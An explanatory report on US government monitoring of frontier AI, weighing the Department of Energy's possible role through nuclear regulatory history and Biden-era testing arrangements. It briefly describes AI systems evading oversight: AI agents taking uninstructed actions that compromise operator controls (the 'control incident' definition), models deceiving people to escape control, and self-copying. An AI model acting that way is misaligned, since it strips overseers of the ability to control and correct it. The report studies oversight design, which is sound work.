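# Government monitoring bodies for frontier AI and the role of the US Department of Energy

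## What a monitoring body does and who could be one

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. A monitoring body is a public body that gathers information about such models, tests them or investigates them, whether or not it has the power to give orders. Governments have long had similar bodies for aircraft, medicines and banks. In the United States, as of December 2026, several federal offices do some of this work for AI, but Congress has not given any of them a binding mandate to do it. Legislators and officials have proposed giving at least part of the role to the Department of Energy (DOE), which owns the country's nuclear weapons laboratories.

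The federal arrangement depends on presidential orders and on agreements that companies can leave. On 2 June 2026, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It directs agencies to design a voluntary framework for developers to give the government access to their strongest models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. Under section 3(c), nothing in that framework authorises a mandatory licence or clearance. The White House finished the framework in August but did not publish it, according to the CBS News report *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

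Then, on 29 September, leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord with Trump. They promised internal controls on their models, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to receive the findings. The accord has no penalties or enforcement mechanism, as NDTV Profit noted in *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026), and does not specify who picks the auditors. The companies have since agreed to hire the auditors by 31 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

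No federal statute requires developers to submit models for testing. Three serious bills would create such a requirement, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), but none has passed.

### Seven functions

"Monitoring" can mean at least seven different jobs. A body can hold one of them without holding the rest.

- Collecting reports. A doctor who diagnoses measles has to notify the health department, which can then spot an outbreak that no single clinic would see. An AI developer might report a large training run, its own test results, or a critical safety incident, meaning an event serious enough that a law requires the developer to report it. Voluntary collections have gaps. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, pointed out that one public database with more than 2,000 entries covered harms that deployed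 systems had already caused, and left out near misses.
- Testing models. Crash-test engineers drive a new car into a barrier and look at the dummy. The AI counterpart is an evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. In red-teaming, experts play the attacker and try to draw dangerous help or behaviour from the model.
- Watching models continuously after release. A water company samples its supply again and again, because last month's clean result tells it little about today's water. Models change in use too: developers update them, and customers connect them to new tools. The September accord leaves this job to the companies' own controls.
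- Setting standards. Any lamp fits any socket because manufacturers follow one specification. In October 2026 three federal agencies published ten voluntary practices for incidents during AI training and evaluation. They define a "control incident", the National Law Review explained in *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, as one where an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls. Developers may ignore the practices, but without some shared definition two companies' incident counts would not be comparable.
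- Approving release. A driver needs a licence before going on the road.
- Investigating accidents. After a plane crash, investigators recover the flight recorder and reconstruct the cause. With an AI model most of the evidence (logs, earlier versions, staff messages) sits on the developer's own servers.
- Imposing penalties. A police officer can write a speeding ticket whether or not the driver hit anyone. For a developer the penalty might be a fine or an order to withdraw the model.

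### Why an evaluator is not a regulator

American car safety is an example of this split. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, crashes cars and publishes ratings, but the power to order a recall belongs to a federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. The institute can buy the cars it tests from a dealer. AI evaluators lack this advantage because, before release, a frontier model usually exists only on machines that the developer controls. An evaluator without legal powers therefore needs the developer's consent even to begin.

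The Commerce Department's testing centre is in that position. It was the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, when it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), now lists it on its web page as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because a September order replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (SI) in official language. Most bills and commentary still use the name CAISI. The centre makes voluntary agreements with developers, leads unclassified evaluations for risks such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, and helps industry write voluntary standards.

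If its staff find that an unreleased model gives real help to someone making a nerve agent, they can tell the developer and other agencies, but they cannot themselves delay the release, order a fix or demand the next version. A developer who disliked the result could also decline to take part again. A regulator needs the power to obtain the model and documents before the test and to act on the findings afterwards.

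Kolt and colleagues listed four requirements for a government body that receives sensitive safety information. It has to keep secrets, understand what it reads, have the resources and legal authority to respond, and be independent enough to respond impartially. Technical skill meets only the second requirement. They also suggested that different kinds of information might go to different bodies, such as cyber findings to a cybersecurity agency.

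People may be franker with an evaluator that has no power to punish them. In aviation, NASA collects pilots' confidential accounts of near misses, while the Federal Aviation Administration can suspend their licences. But that scheme works alongside a regulator, so it would be a poor argument for having no regulator at all.

### Three sources of authority

A statute is the firmest basis for a monitoring body because it can bind companies directly and stands until Congress repeals it or a court strikes it down. Several possible monitors already have a statutory basis. The Future of Life Institute's *US Federal Agencies*, a map of federal AI work from the Biden years, traces the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to an act of 2018 and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to the consumer and competition laws it enforces. A new president cannot abolish such a body by signing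 an order, but can still leave it weak. By the summer of 2026, CISA was on its third acting director and had lost about a third of its staff in a year, according to *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide by Horizon, an organisation that places technical specialists in federal offices.

An executive order is an instruction from the president to the executive branch. It can bind a private company only by drawing on a power that Congress has already granted. President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to require reports from developers. Trump's order of June 2026 invoked no comparable power, and a commentary in Just Security argued that without one he could not lawfully have created a licensing system. The next president can revoke an order on the first day in office, as Trump did with Biden's in January 2025.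 The fate of an office set up under a revoked order is less predictable. The AI Safety Institute was founded as a result of Biden's order and survived its revocation, but with a new name and, in the words of the *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, a "pro-innovation" purpose.

Voluntary agreements are formally the weakest of the three. Trump called the September accord "morally binding". Such an agreement can survive a change of administration, but the new officials can stop using it and the company can withdraw. The Atlantic Council, a think tank, concluded in *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets for AI* that only legislation would bind the next administration as well as this one.

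In practice, companies have had less choice than the word "voluntary" suggests. In June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's model Fable 5 using export controls, which rest on a statute about sending technology abroad. The Cato Institute's *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* reports that a senior official has since said the administration would probably use export controls again on a company that did not "cooperate". *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system. If that is right, the United States has a form of release approval, but it has no published criteria and Congress has made no agency answerable for it. Cato complains that outsiders cannot tell when a company has broken its side of the bargain, or which office decides.

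### Which models count

Whatever its powers, a monitoring body needs a rule for which models it covers. Many laws and bills use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that computers perform while training a model. The usual threshold is 10^26 operations, a 1 followed by 26 zeros. A common rule of thumb for language models turns this into something easier to picture:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

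Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the word fragments in its training text. A model with one trillion parameters (10^12) and about 17 trillion tokens of text (1.7 × 10^13) takes roughly 10^26 operations to train. If one chip performs 10^15 operations a second, 10,000 chips need 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days. Real training runs take longer because chips run well below full speed. A company would need a very large data centre to train such a model.

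Biden's order required reporting on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if they learned mainly from genetic sequences. The FRONTIER Act, now in Congress, also uses the 10^26 threshold. So did a Utah bill that failed in 2026, which reserved its heaviest duties for developers earning at least $500 million a year (*White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, Broadband Breakfast, 2026).

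Compute is a useful threshold because a developer can estimate it before training starts, and an inspector can check the figure against the chips used and how long they ran. But it measures the effort put into training rather than the danger the model poses, which is what matters. As training methods improve, a model below the threshold can do what once took a model above it. Genetic models had a lower threshold because even a fairly small system could be dangerous in biology.

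Under the June 2026 order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) instead uses a classified benchmark of models' cyber abilities to help decide which ones are "covered". This measures the danger more directly, at least for cyberattacks. But a developer cannot work out in advance from a public number whether its model will qualify, and the benchmark does not cover biological or chemical weapons.

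### The candidates

CAISI has agreements with developers and experience testing their models, but its standing within the administration became uncertain during 2026. The NSA, the signals-intelligence and cybersecurity agency inside the Department of War (formerly the Defense Department), has deep technical skill and can handle secrets. Horizon's guide reports that OpenAI and others wanted a civilian agency to handle evaluation instead. CISA, part of Homeland Security, defends civilian federal networks and advises the operators of critical infrastructure. The Treasury had little to do with AI policy before the spring of 2026, but the June order put it in charge of a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities and gave it a role in designing the testing framework.

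Two other bodies already have enforcement powers, though Congress granted those powers for other purposes. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers export controls, so it can restrict who receives chips abroad and, since June, who receives models there. The FTC polices unfair business conduct and is reportedly investigating OpenAI over a hack of the AI company Hugging Face.

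States have gone further than Congress. According to Tam's *United States*, California has since January 2026 required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028. A state office can therefore have a binding mandate that no federal office has.

The remaining option is a new agency. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence (Kyler, *Legislation to control AI is promising, but we need the whole world*, 2026). Representative Pramila Jayapal has outlined a National AI Charter Authority, modeled on bank supervision and funded by fees from the companies it charters (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies*, 2026).

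### The Department of Energy

Despite its name, DOE maintains the nuclear weapons stockpile, pays for much of the country's basic research in physics, and runs some of the world's most powerful supercomputers. Three of its 17 national laboratories (Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia) are weapons laboratories under the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a semi-autonomous agency within DOE that Congress set up in 2000. The NNSA looks after warheads, works against the spread of nuclear weapons, and responds to radiological emergencies. The Future of Life Institute's map put its budget at about $25 billion a year.

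The government owns most of the laboratories but does not run them day to day. A contractor, such as a university, a company or a partnership, hires the scientists and manages the site, while DOE sets the mission and funds the work. Most of the people who would test a model are therefore contractor employees. They can hold security clearances and work with weapons secrets, but they have no authority to give a private company orders. Those orders would have to come from federal officials acting under a statute.

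DOE regulates in some areas, such as the efficiency of household appliances, but its AI work has not been regulatory. The department describes adversarial testing of models against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats on its *Artificial Intelligence* page (2024), and the Future of Life Institute listed DOE's Biden-era AI coordinating office as "not expected to be regulatory in nature". The June 2026 order gave DOE no task, but a companion memorandum on national security assigned it tasks that included helping with an AI test range.

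The laboratories also work for other agencies. The government could therefore use DOE's scientists without making DOE the regulator. Commerce, or a new regulator, could hold the legal power over developers and pay Livermore or Los Alamos to do the classified testing.

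## The nuclear precedent: one agency that promoted and policed an industry, 1946 to 1988

The Department of Energy grew out of an agency that had to both promote and police a dangerous industry. Congress created the five-member Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1946 and gave the government a near-total monopoly on nuclear technology. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened the industry to private companies. From then on, the AEC had to make weapons, promote commercial nuclear power and protect the public from its hazards. Walker and Wellock (2010), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, judge that these duties "proved to be incompatible" inside one agency.

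The United States had no urgent need for more electricity in 1954, but officials hurried to develop nuclear power, largely because they feared that the Soviet Union or Britain would get ahead. One commissioner spoke of a "nuclear power race". Utilities hesitated because of the cost and the danger, so the AEC offered them research at its national laboratories and seven years' free use of government-owned fuel. It also tried to write safety rules that would not frighten investors away. Commissioner Willard Libby said in 1955 that the great hazard was that unnecessary regulation would kill the technology at birth.

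### A reactor near Detroit

The AEC licensed a plant in two steps. It issued a construction permit if the company's safety analysis looked acceptable, and an operating licence once the finished plant met its requirements. Nobody had enough experience to write general standards for every part of a reactor, so the staff judged each application separately. A panel of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, also reviewed applications independently.

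In January 1956 a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build a fast breeder reactor within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. Engineers knew far less about this design than about the water-cooled reactors in earlier applications. The advisers told the AEC that it lacked the information to be sure the plant could run there without endangering the public. In June the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, told a congressional hearing that he would attend the groundbreaking on 8 August, to show that industry was making progress. The commission had not yet decided whether to allow the plant. The day after Strauss spoke, another commissioner, Thomas Murray, disclosed the advisers' doubts.

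The governor of Michigan asked for the advisers' report, and the AEC refused. It offered Congress's atomic energy committee a copy only if the committee kept it secret. On 2 August the commissioners approved the permit by three votes to one, adding the word "conditional". One commissioner in the majority explained that waiting for reasonable assurance of safety might delay a very important programme.

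The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025) treats the case of this plant, Fermi 1, as an early sign of the conflict between promotion and regulation. In October 1966 a loose piece of metal blocked the reactor's coolant and some of the fuel melted, though there was no dangerous release. The accident does not show that the commissioners had been careless, since the company had agreed to run tests on the open questions, and Walker and Wellock credit the AEC's staff with serious work on safety. But safety was a matter of judgement, and officials who could not count on anyone building a reactor could easily assume that someone would settle the remaining doubts later.

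The congressional committee's staff considered splitting the agency soon afterwards but advised against it, mainly because a purely regulatory body would struggle to recruit qualified people. A new AI agency would also face this difficulty. Congress instead made the advisory committee a statutory body, made its licensing reports public and required public hearings on reactor applications. The AEC disliked all three changes but accepted them because they were attached to an insurance bill it badly wanted.

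### Who pays after an accident

The bill became the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Private insurers would cover $60 million per reactor, more than they offered any other industry, but a severe accident could cost much more. A General Electric manager told Congress that without further cover the company would stop work on a plant it was already building. The act added $500 million of government cover and capped liability at the combined $560 million. Senator Clinton Anderson chose the $500 million rather arbitrarily, since no one could reliably estimate the damage.

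Starting in 1975, Congress replaced the government's layer of coverage with an industry pool. The Congressional Research Service (2025) describes the current layers, and the NRC's *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* gives the total.

| | 1957 | Current |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | $60 million per reactor | $500 million per site |
| Second layer | $500 million from the government | Up to about $158 million from each large reactor |
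| Total | $560 million | More than $16 billion |

Suppose an accident does $3 billion of damage to the public. The plant's own insurance pays the first $500 million. The owners of all the large reactors in the country, of which there are about 95, then split the other $2.5 billion equally by reactor, or roughly $26 million for each one.

Victims can therefore be compensated even if one company becomes insolvent. In return, the act caps the industry's liability, and Congress decides whether anyone pays more beyond that cap. The public carries the risk of the worst accidents, which amounts to a subsidy. Walker and Wellock call the act "largely promotional in motivation", even though it protects victims.

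### The split of 1974

By the late 1960s the AEC was losing the public's trust. It declined to regulate the hot water that nuclear plants discharged into rivers, arguing that the law gave it power only over radiation. In 1969 two scientists at Lawrence Livermore, a laboratory the AEC funded, calculated that if everyone in the country received the permitted dose of radiation, 17,000 more people a year would get cancer. Most radiation specialists thought this estimate far too high, because the limit applied to a person standing at a plant's boundary all year. The AEC nevertheless proposed design targets in 1971 that would in effect cut permitted releases about a hundredfold. Many critics doubted that it would enforce them.

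The same year, a federal court ruled that the AEC's narrow reading of a new environmental law made a mockery of that law. James Schlesinger, the AEC's new chairman, told the industry that the agency would now act as a referee and would not fight the industry's political battles. Critics still said the AEC could not be trusted to police an industry it also promoted.

The oil crisis of 1973 gave President Richard Nixon another reason to split the Atomic Energy Commission, because a separate licensing agency might approve plants faster. The reform therefore had support both from people who wanted more reactors and from people who distrusted them. President Gerald Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on 11 October 1974. The two agencies it created opened on 19 January 1975 (Wellock and Boyle, 2025, *Atomic Fission*). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over civilian safety. The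 Energy Research and Development Administration took the laboratories, reactor development and the weapons programme, and became part of the new Department of Energy on 1 October 1977.

Congress had to decide how much expertise to move to the new regulator. The administration's original bill would have had the regulator rely on the research agency's staff or outside contractors for safety studies. The Senate Committee on Government Operations rejected this in *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (1974). It wanted the regulator to have its own research managers and a right of access to the laboratories, so that it would not depend on the promoters of nuclear power for information. The committee expected the regulatory staff to grow from 1,400 to 1,923 in a year, and the operating budget from $54.4 million to $125.4 million. An AI regulator that hired DOE's laboratories would likewise need enough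 specialists of its own to choose the tests and question the results.

Some people think the split was a mistake. The commentator Devanney argues that the AEC's double role worked, since plants of the late 1960s produced some of the cheapest electricity ever and harmed no member of the public. The safety record is weak evidence for this, because plants under the NRC have a similar one. The cost argument is stronger, because people blame a safety regulator for accidents but rarely for useful plants that were never built. *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation*, by Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues, traces five decades of attempts to reform the NRC, up to the ADVANCE Act of 2024 and an executive order from President Trump.

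### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water escaped from the reactor. The control panel readings confused the operators, who turned the emergency cooling down to a trickle, and about half the core melted. The containment building held and very little radiation got out, but about 144,000 people left the area.

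President Jimmy Carter appointed the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, which severely criticized the NRC. More than four years after the split, one NRC commissioner said the agency was still "fundamentally geared to trying to nurture a growing industry". Congress had changed the mandate, but many of the same officials were doing the work. The inquiry found that the NRC was so absorbed in licensing new plants that it had not put overall safety first. When a safety problem affected several plants, the staff could label it "generic" and license each plant without solving it. Shortly before the accident, the main inspector for Unit 2 had finished an inspection by reading records and interviewing staff, without physically examining any equipment.

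The NRC had also received a warning. In September 1977, operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio wrongly shut off emergency cooling in similar circumstances, without serious harm. The NRC's bulletin on the incident listed it as a valve malfunction and left out the operators' mistake. An NRC inspector spent about five months trying to interest superiors in the danger, then went directly to two commissioners and met with them a week before the Three Mile Island accident.

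Utilities already had to report such events. But they had a financial reason to play down anything that might bring stricter rules, and the NRC made little effort to review the reports systematically. A law that requires AI developers to report critical safety incidents could fail in the same way if the agency receiving the reports has too few people to analyse them.

### Inspectors on site, and inspection by competitors

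The inquiry wanted a single administrator to replace the NRC's five commissioners. Carter kept the commissioners but gave their chairman more power. The NRC tightened operator training, opened an office to study operating data and sped up an existing programme to station inspectors permanently at the plants. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders* traces the idea to an AEC trial in 1974. Twenty inspectors were in place in 1978, and by 1981 every operating plant site had at least one. The visiting inspector at Three Mile Island had looked only at the paperwork, but a resident inspector can walk through the plant on an ordinary day and compare the paperwork with the equipment.

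The industry also began to inspect itself. Utility executives later told the NRC that in April and May 1979, before the inquiry had reported, they decided they needed a way to make one another concentrate on safety. They founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *40 Years After Three Mile Island, Nuclear Plants Are Among the Safest* describes how operators from similar plants travel from site to site and criticise each other's practices.

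Devanney credits Price-Anderson for getting owners to inspect each other's plants, since they would all help pay for an accident at any one of them. That is plausible, but the industry pool existed before Three Mile Island and had not led to mutual inspection on its own. Fear that another meltdown would end the industry probably mattered at least as much. INPO also works alongside a regulator that can shut a plant down.

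AI developers have no comparable pool, so an accident at one company does not automatically oblige the others to pay. Some developers now agree to host outside assessors, but a nuclear plant's owner cannot refuse the NRC's inspectors.

### Who watched the weapons plants

The 1974 split covered commercial power. DOE and its predecessor continued both to run production at the weapons plants and to judge whether it was safe, and the NRC had no power to license the plants. DOE's contractors operated old reactors that made plutonium and tritium for warheads, as well as factories that handled the material.

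The Chernobyl disaster of April 1986 made this harder to defend. One of DOE's production reactors, at Hanford in Washington State, used graphite, like Chernobyl's, and lacked the kind of containment building that commercial plants had. In 1987 a National Academies panel reported that DOE depended almost entirely on its contractors to identify safety problems, and recommended independent oversight. By the summer of 1988 the remaining production reactors, at Savannah River in South Carolina, had been shut down over safety concerns.

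In September 1988 Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board so that outside experts would review safety in the weapons complex. The president nominates its five members and the Senate confirms them. They can investigate, hold hearings, demand documents and send recommendations to the energy secretary, who must publicly accept or reject each one. They cannot fine a contractor, close a building or halt weapons production.

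DOE had plenty of nuclear expertise throughout this period but lacked independence from the production targets it was trying to meet. This history is therefore a warning about letting DOE judge its own AI systems or those of its partner companies. It is weaker evidence against DOE testing a model in which it has no stake.

### How far the analogy holds

The United States has fewer than a hundred commercial reactors in operation. They stay where they were built, most are decades old, and a resident inspector can get to know one over several years. A developer can change an AI model in an afternoon, and anyone who obtains the file with its parameters can copy it. Shutting down a reactor takes the hazard out of service, but an order to withdraw a model doesn't affect copies already on other people's computers.

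The government also started from a much stronger position in nuclear power than in frontier AI, where private firms have the head start. It had a monopoly on nuclear power until 1954, and its laboratories built and ran reactors before private utilities did.

Nuclear regulation has also moved slowly. The NRC's first comprehensive system for inspecting plants by risk and performance dates from 2000, according to EIRP (2026), a research group on energy policy. The agency had opened 25 years earlier. An AI regulator working at that speed would be writing rules for models no longer in use.

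Frontier AI resembles the nuclear industry of 1956 more closely than the mature one. Regulators then had little operating experience and no accepted way to calculate the chance of a disaster, and they worried that caution would let a rival country take the lead. The uncertainty lasted more than two decades. A major study in 1975 concluded that reactor risks were very small compared with risks such as fires and dam failures, but the NRC withdrew its full endorsement of the study's summary in January 1979, two months before the Three Mile Island accident.

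*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) nonetheless argues for borrowing from nuclear institutions. A nuclear regulator can keep track of reactors and fuel because they are physical, scarce and expensive, as are the computers that train frontier models. Advanced AI chips have a narrower supply chain, with only one to three manufacturers at many steps, while each of the controlled nuclear goods that Belfield considers has between 6 and 59 worldwide.

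Belfield's plan would first require companies to tell the government about upcoming frontier training runs. Later they might have to submit a safety case, as nuclear plant operators do, giving a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe. Auditors would check how large data centres were using their chips, and regulators could eventually block a model's release. Governments could deny large quantities of advanced chips to any company that refused to take part.

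This answers part of the objection about copying, because the government would act before there was anything to copy. It works only while dangerous models need enormous, visible data centres. Belfield accepts that the case would be much weaker if better algorithms reduced the computing power required, or if developers learned to spread training across many sites. Even if neither happened, inspectors monitoring the chips would have little control over a finished model that someone had stolen or published.

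Belfield also proposes an international agency that would both share the benefits of AI and enforce safeguards, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear technology. This would revive the combination of promotion and policing that Congress ended in the United States in 1974. The combination is easier to justify internationally, because such an agency cannot force countries to join and has to offer them something, whereas a national regulator can require companies by law to comply.

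## The first federal arrangement for frontier AI, 2023 to January 2025

President Biden created the first federal arrangement for frontier AI by executive order, whereas Congress had given the nuclear regulator its powers by statute. Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, signed on 30 October 2023, directed the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies building the largest models and DOE to develop ways of testing models for weapons risks. It did not authorize any agency to stop a model's release.

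### What companies had to report

The reporting duty applied to "dual-use foundation models", the order's term for general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security or public health. Such a model might help a non-expert make a biological weapon, find and exploit software flaws automatically, or deceive people to escape their control. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards. Until Commerce set a technical definition, companies had to report on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations.

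Developers had to describe their current and planned training runs and how they protected them from attack, as well as who held each model's weights (its parameters) and how they guarded them. They also had to hand over the results of red-team tests and explain what they had done about any problems. Until NIST published guidance on testing, developers had to report the results of any tests they had run on subjects such as biological weapons, software vulnerabilities and a model's ability to copy itself. The order did not require them to run those tests, so a developer that had not tested for a danger had no results to report on it.

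Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' location and computing power. The threshold was a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations a second, enough to reach 10^26 operations in just under 12 days. The government could therefore learn about a site capable of training a covered model before anyone used it to train one. Commerce also had to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models on their machines.

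The Defense Production Act, the legal basis for the domestic reports, lets the president demand information to judge whether American industry can supply the national defence. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security explained how this applied to AI in a proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024). The bureau argued that makers of military aircraft, sensors and cybersecurity software were starting to build AI into their products, so the government needed to know who was developing the strongest models, whether the models were reliable and whether an enemy could sabotage them. It said the government also needed to prepare for adversaries using such models to develop weapons.

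That argument is reasonable, but it is an indirect basis for monitoring mostly civilian products. The order used only the act's power to gather information. If a company reported that its model gave real help with a biological weapon, Commerce could ask further questions, but the reporting scheme did not let it order a fix.

The bureau sent a mandatory survey to developers on 26 January 2024. In September it proposed that companies notify it each quarter of any covered training run or cluster they planned in the next six months. The bureau would then send detailed questions, which the company would have 30 days to answer, and would keep the answers confidential.

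The reporting burden would have been light. The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and that responding would take them about 5,000 hours a year in total. Almost no model then in use had taken 10^26 operations to train. Commerce was rightly setting up its reporting system slightly ahead of the models it was meant to cover, but it had little time to show that the system worked. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policies, still listed the rule as a proposal in mid-November.

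### What DOE had to build

The White House order gave the energy secretary 270 days, until late July 2024, to draw up a plan for AI evaluation tools and testbeds and start carrying it out. A testbed is a facility where researchers can run the same rigorous test repeatedly. At a minimum, DOE's tools had to show whether a model could produce outputs that posed nuclear, nonproliferation, biological, chemical, critical-infrastructure or energy-security threats. They also had to work on models somewhat more capable than those available at the time. DOE had to develop guardrails against the same threats.

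This remit was much wider than nuclear weapons, but DOE had to pay for the work out of money Congress had already provided. The order did not require any developer to give DOE a model to test, and the written reports went to Commerce.

### The AI Safety Institute

The order also required NIST to write guidelines for red-teaming and for evaluating dangerous capabilities. Those instructions did not mention a new institute, but Commerce set up the US AI Safety Institute inside NIST to do the work. The institute issued its first draft guidance in July 2024.

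On 29 August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each company would give the institute access to major new models before and after public release, and would work with it on research into measuring and reducing risks. The institute also planned to suggest safety improvements to the companies, working closely with its British counterpart.

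Pre-release access in the United States therefore began when two companies signed agreements. NIST was a sensible home for an institute that depended on companies' consent, since it had worked on measurement and standards for more than 120 years. The institute could test models but could not compel developers to do anything. Oddly, the power to make developers answer questions belonged to the export-control bureau, which did not test models.

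### Who tested for which risk

A year after the order, Biden set out which agencies should do which tests. The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), dated 24 October, made the AI Safety Institute the government's main point of contact for developers and the lead for unclassified testing for most risks. Agencies that held relevant secrets would do classified testing.

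| Risk | Unclassified testing | Classified testing |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | AI Safety Institute | NSA |
| Chemical and biological weapons | AI Safety Institute | No lead agency yet; DOE, Homeland Security and the institute to write a roadmap |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | DOE, mainly through the NNSA | DOE, mainly through the NNSA |
| Models acting autonomously | AI Safety Institute | None assigned |

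Nuclear risk was the only risk that the memorandum took away from the institute altogether. It gave no reason, but the law on nuclear secrets explains most of the decision, because an institute set up for unclassified work could not do the testing. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about nuclear weapons design is Restricted Data, which is secret from the moment it exists. If a model produces a design for part of a warhead, a tester who wants to know whether it would work has to compare it with real designs or ask someone who has worked on them, and those people and documents are mostly in the NNSA's laboratories. If the design is right, the transcript of the test is itself likely to be secret, and the tester needs a lawful place to keep it.

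Knowledge of dangerous biology is much more scattered. Much of it is published, and the experts work in universities, hospitals and several federal departments, so no agency was the obvious custodian. Secret government experiments on biological weapons also look suspicious to other countries, so the memorandum told the agencies to make sure nobody could mistake their evaluations for offensive weapons development. Homeland Security would supply information about threats and help interpret the results. DOE would start a pilot project to provide expertise and secure facilities.

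The NNSA's instructions were the most detailed. It had to try to build a system for automated tests and human red-teaming, with the technical and legal means to bring in a company's model securely. It would then have 30 days from receiving a frontier model to complete an initial evaluation. Its staff would test the model as supplied and, where appropriate, after fine-tuning, extra training that can bring out abilities the original model does not readily show. Testing fine-tuned versions matters because anyone who stole or downloaded the weights could also fine-tune the model. Each year DOE would report to the president on its findings and any need for corrective action.

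The 30 days would start only when a developer made the model available, and all testing of private companies' models was voluntary. Agencies had to share their results with the institute, which would pass any serious finding and recommendation to the developer. The memorandum did not specify what would happen if the developer released the model anyway.

On 20 November the institute announced a taskforce to coordinate this work, called Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS), which it chaired. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists founding members including the Defense Department and its NSA, DOE and ten of its national laboratories, Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. The members would develop new evaluations together and hold joint red-teaming exercises. Through the taskforce, the institute, a small civilian office,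 could draw on weapons scientists and intelligence specialists it did not employ.

All this came very late in Biden's term. The earliest deadline for any of the new testing work was 21 February 2025, 120 days after the memorandum and a month after Biden left office.

### Early proposals for an overseer

Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wanted more than reports and voluntary tests. In September 2023 they proposed a framework for an oversight body that would license AI companies and audit the applicants. Its staff would follow strict conflict-of-interest rules, to stop the industry from capturing its regulator. The framework did not specify which department, if any, should house the body.

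In a letter dated 16 April 2024, Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King proposed rules for models trained with more than 10^26 operations that were either general-purpose or meant for fields such as bioengineering (U.S. Senate, 2024). A developer would notify a federal overseer before starting a training run and would need a licence before releasing the model. Licences could be tiered, so that a developer might publish a low-risk model for anyone to download but offer a riskier one only to vetted customers.

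The senators listed four possible overseers.

- A new interagency body, modelled on the committee that reviews foreign investments for security risks. It could draw on experts from many departments.
- The Commerce Department, using NIST and the export-control bureau.
- DOE, because of its high-performance computing, its national laboratories and its long experience with Restricted Data and other classified information.
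- A new agency, because the risks did not fit neatly into any existing agency's territory.

They did not choose between the options, but they said any overseer would need both AI scientists and specialists in biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear security, whom other agencies could lend. Their reasons for DOE all concerned its expertise and assets. They did not discuss in the letter whether a department that builds supercomputers and develops AI for its own missions would be a good judge of the industry that supplies it.

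The licence test would cover only whether a model had enough safeguards against helping with biological, chemical, cyber or nuclear weapons. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that has long warned about losing control of advanced AI, thought this too narrow. Its *Response to Romney, Reed, Moran, King Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024) argued that a highly autonomous system could cause a catastrophe even in the hands of well-meaning people. The criticism is fair because a model that refused every question about weapons but evaded its operators' control could have passed the senators' test, even though Biden's order had already listed evasion of human control as a danger.

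By December the four senators, joined by Maggie Hassan, had chosen Commerce. The U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office there, led by a Senate-confirmed official. The bill gives no reason for the choice, but Commerce already had the AI Safety Institute and the bureau that surveyed developers.

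The office would design an evaluation that each developer had to run on its own model, which FedScoop called a "take-home test". The test would measure risk against a baseline of what a person could do without such a model. If a chemist could already make a poison using a library, the test would count only the extra help from the model. The developer would submit the results and any other material the office requested. If the office chose to start a review, it would have 90 days to complete it and could then prohibit the model's release.

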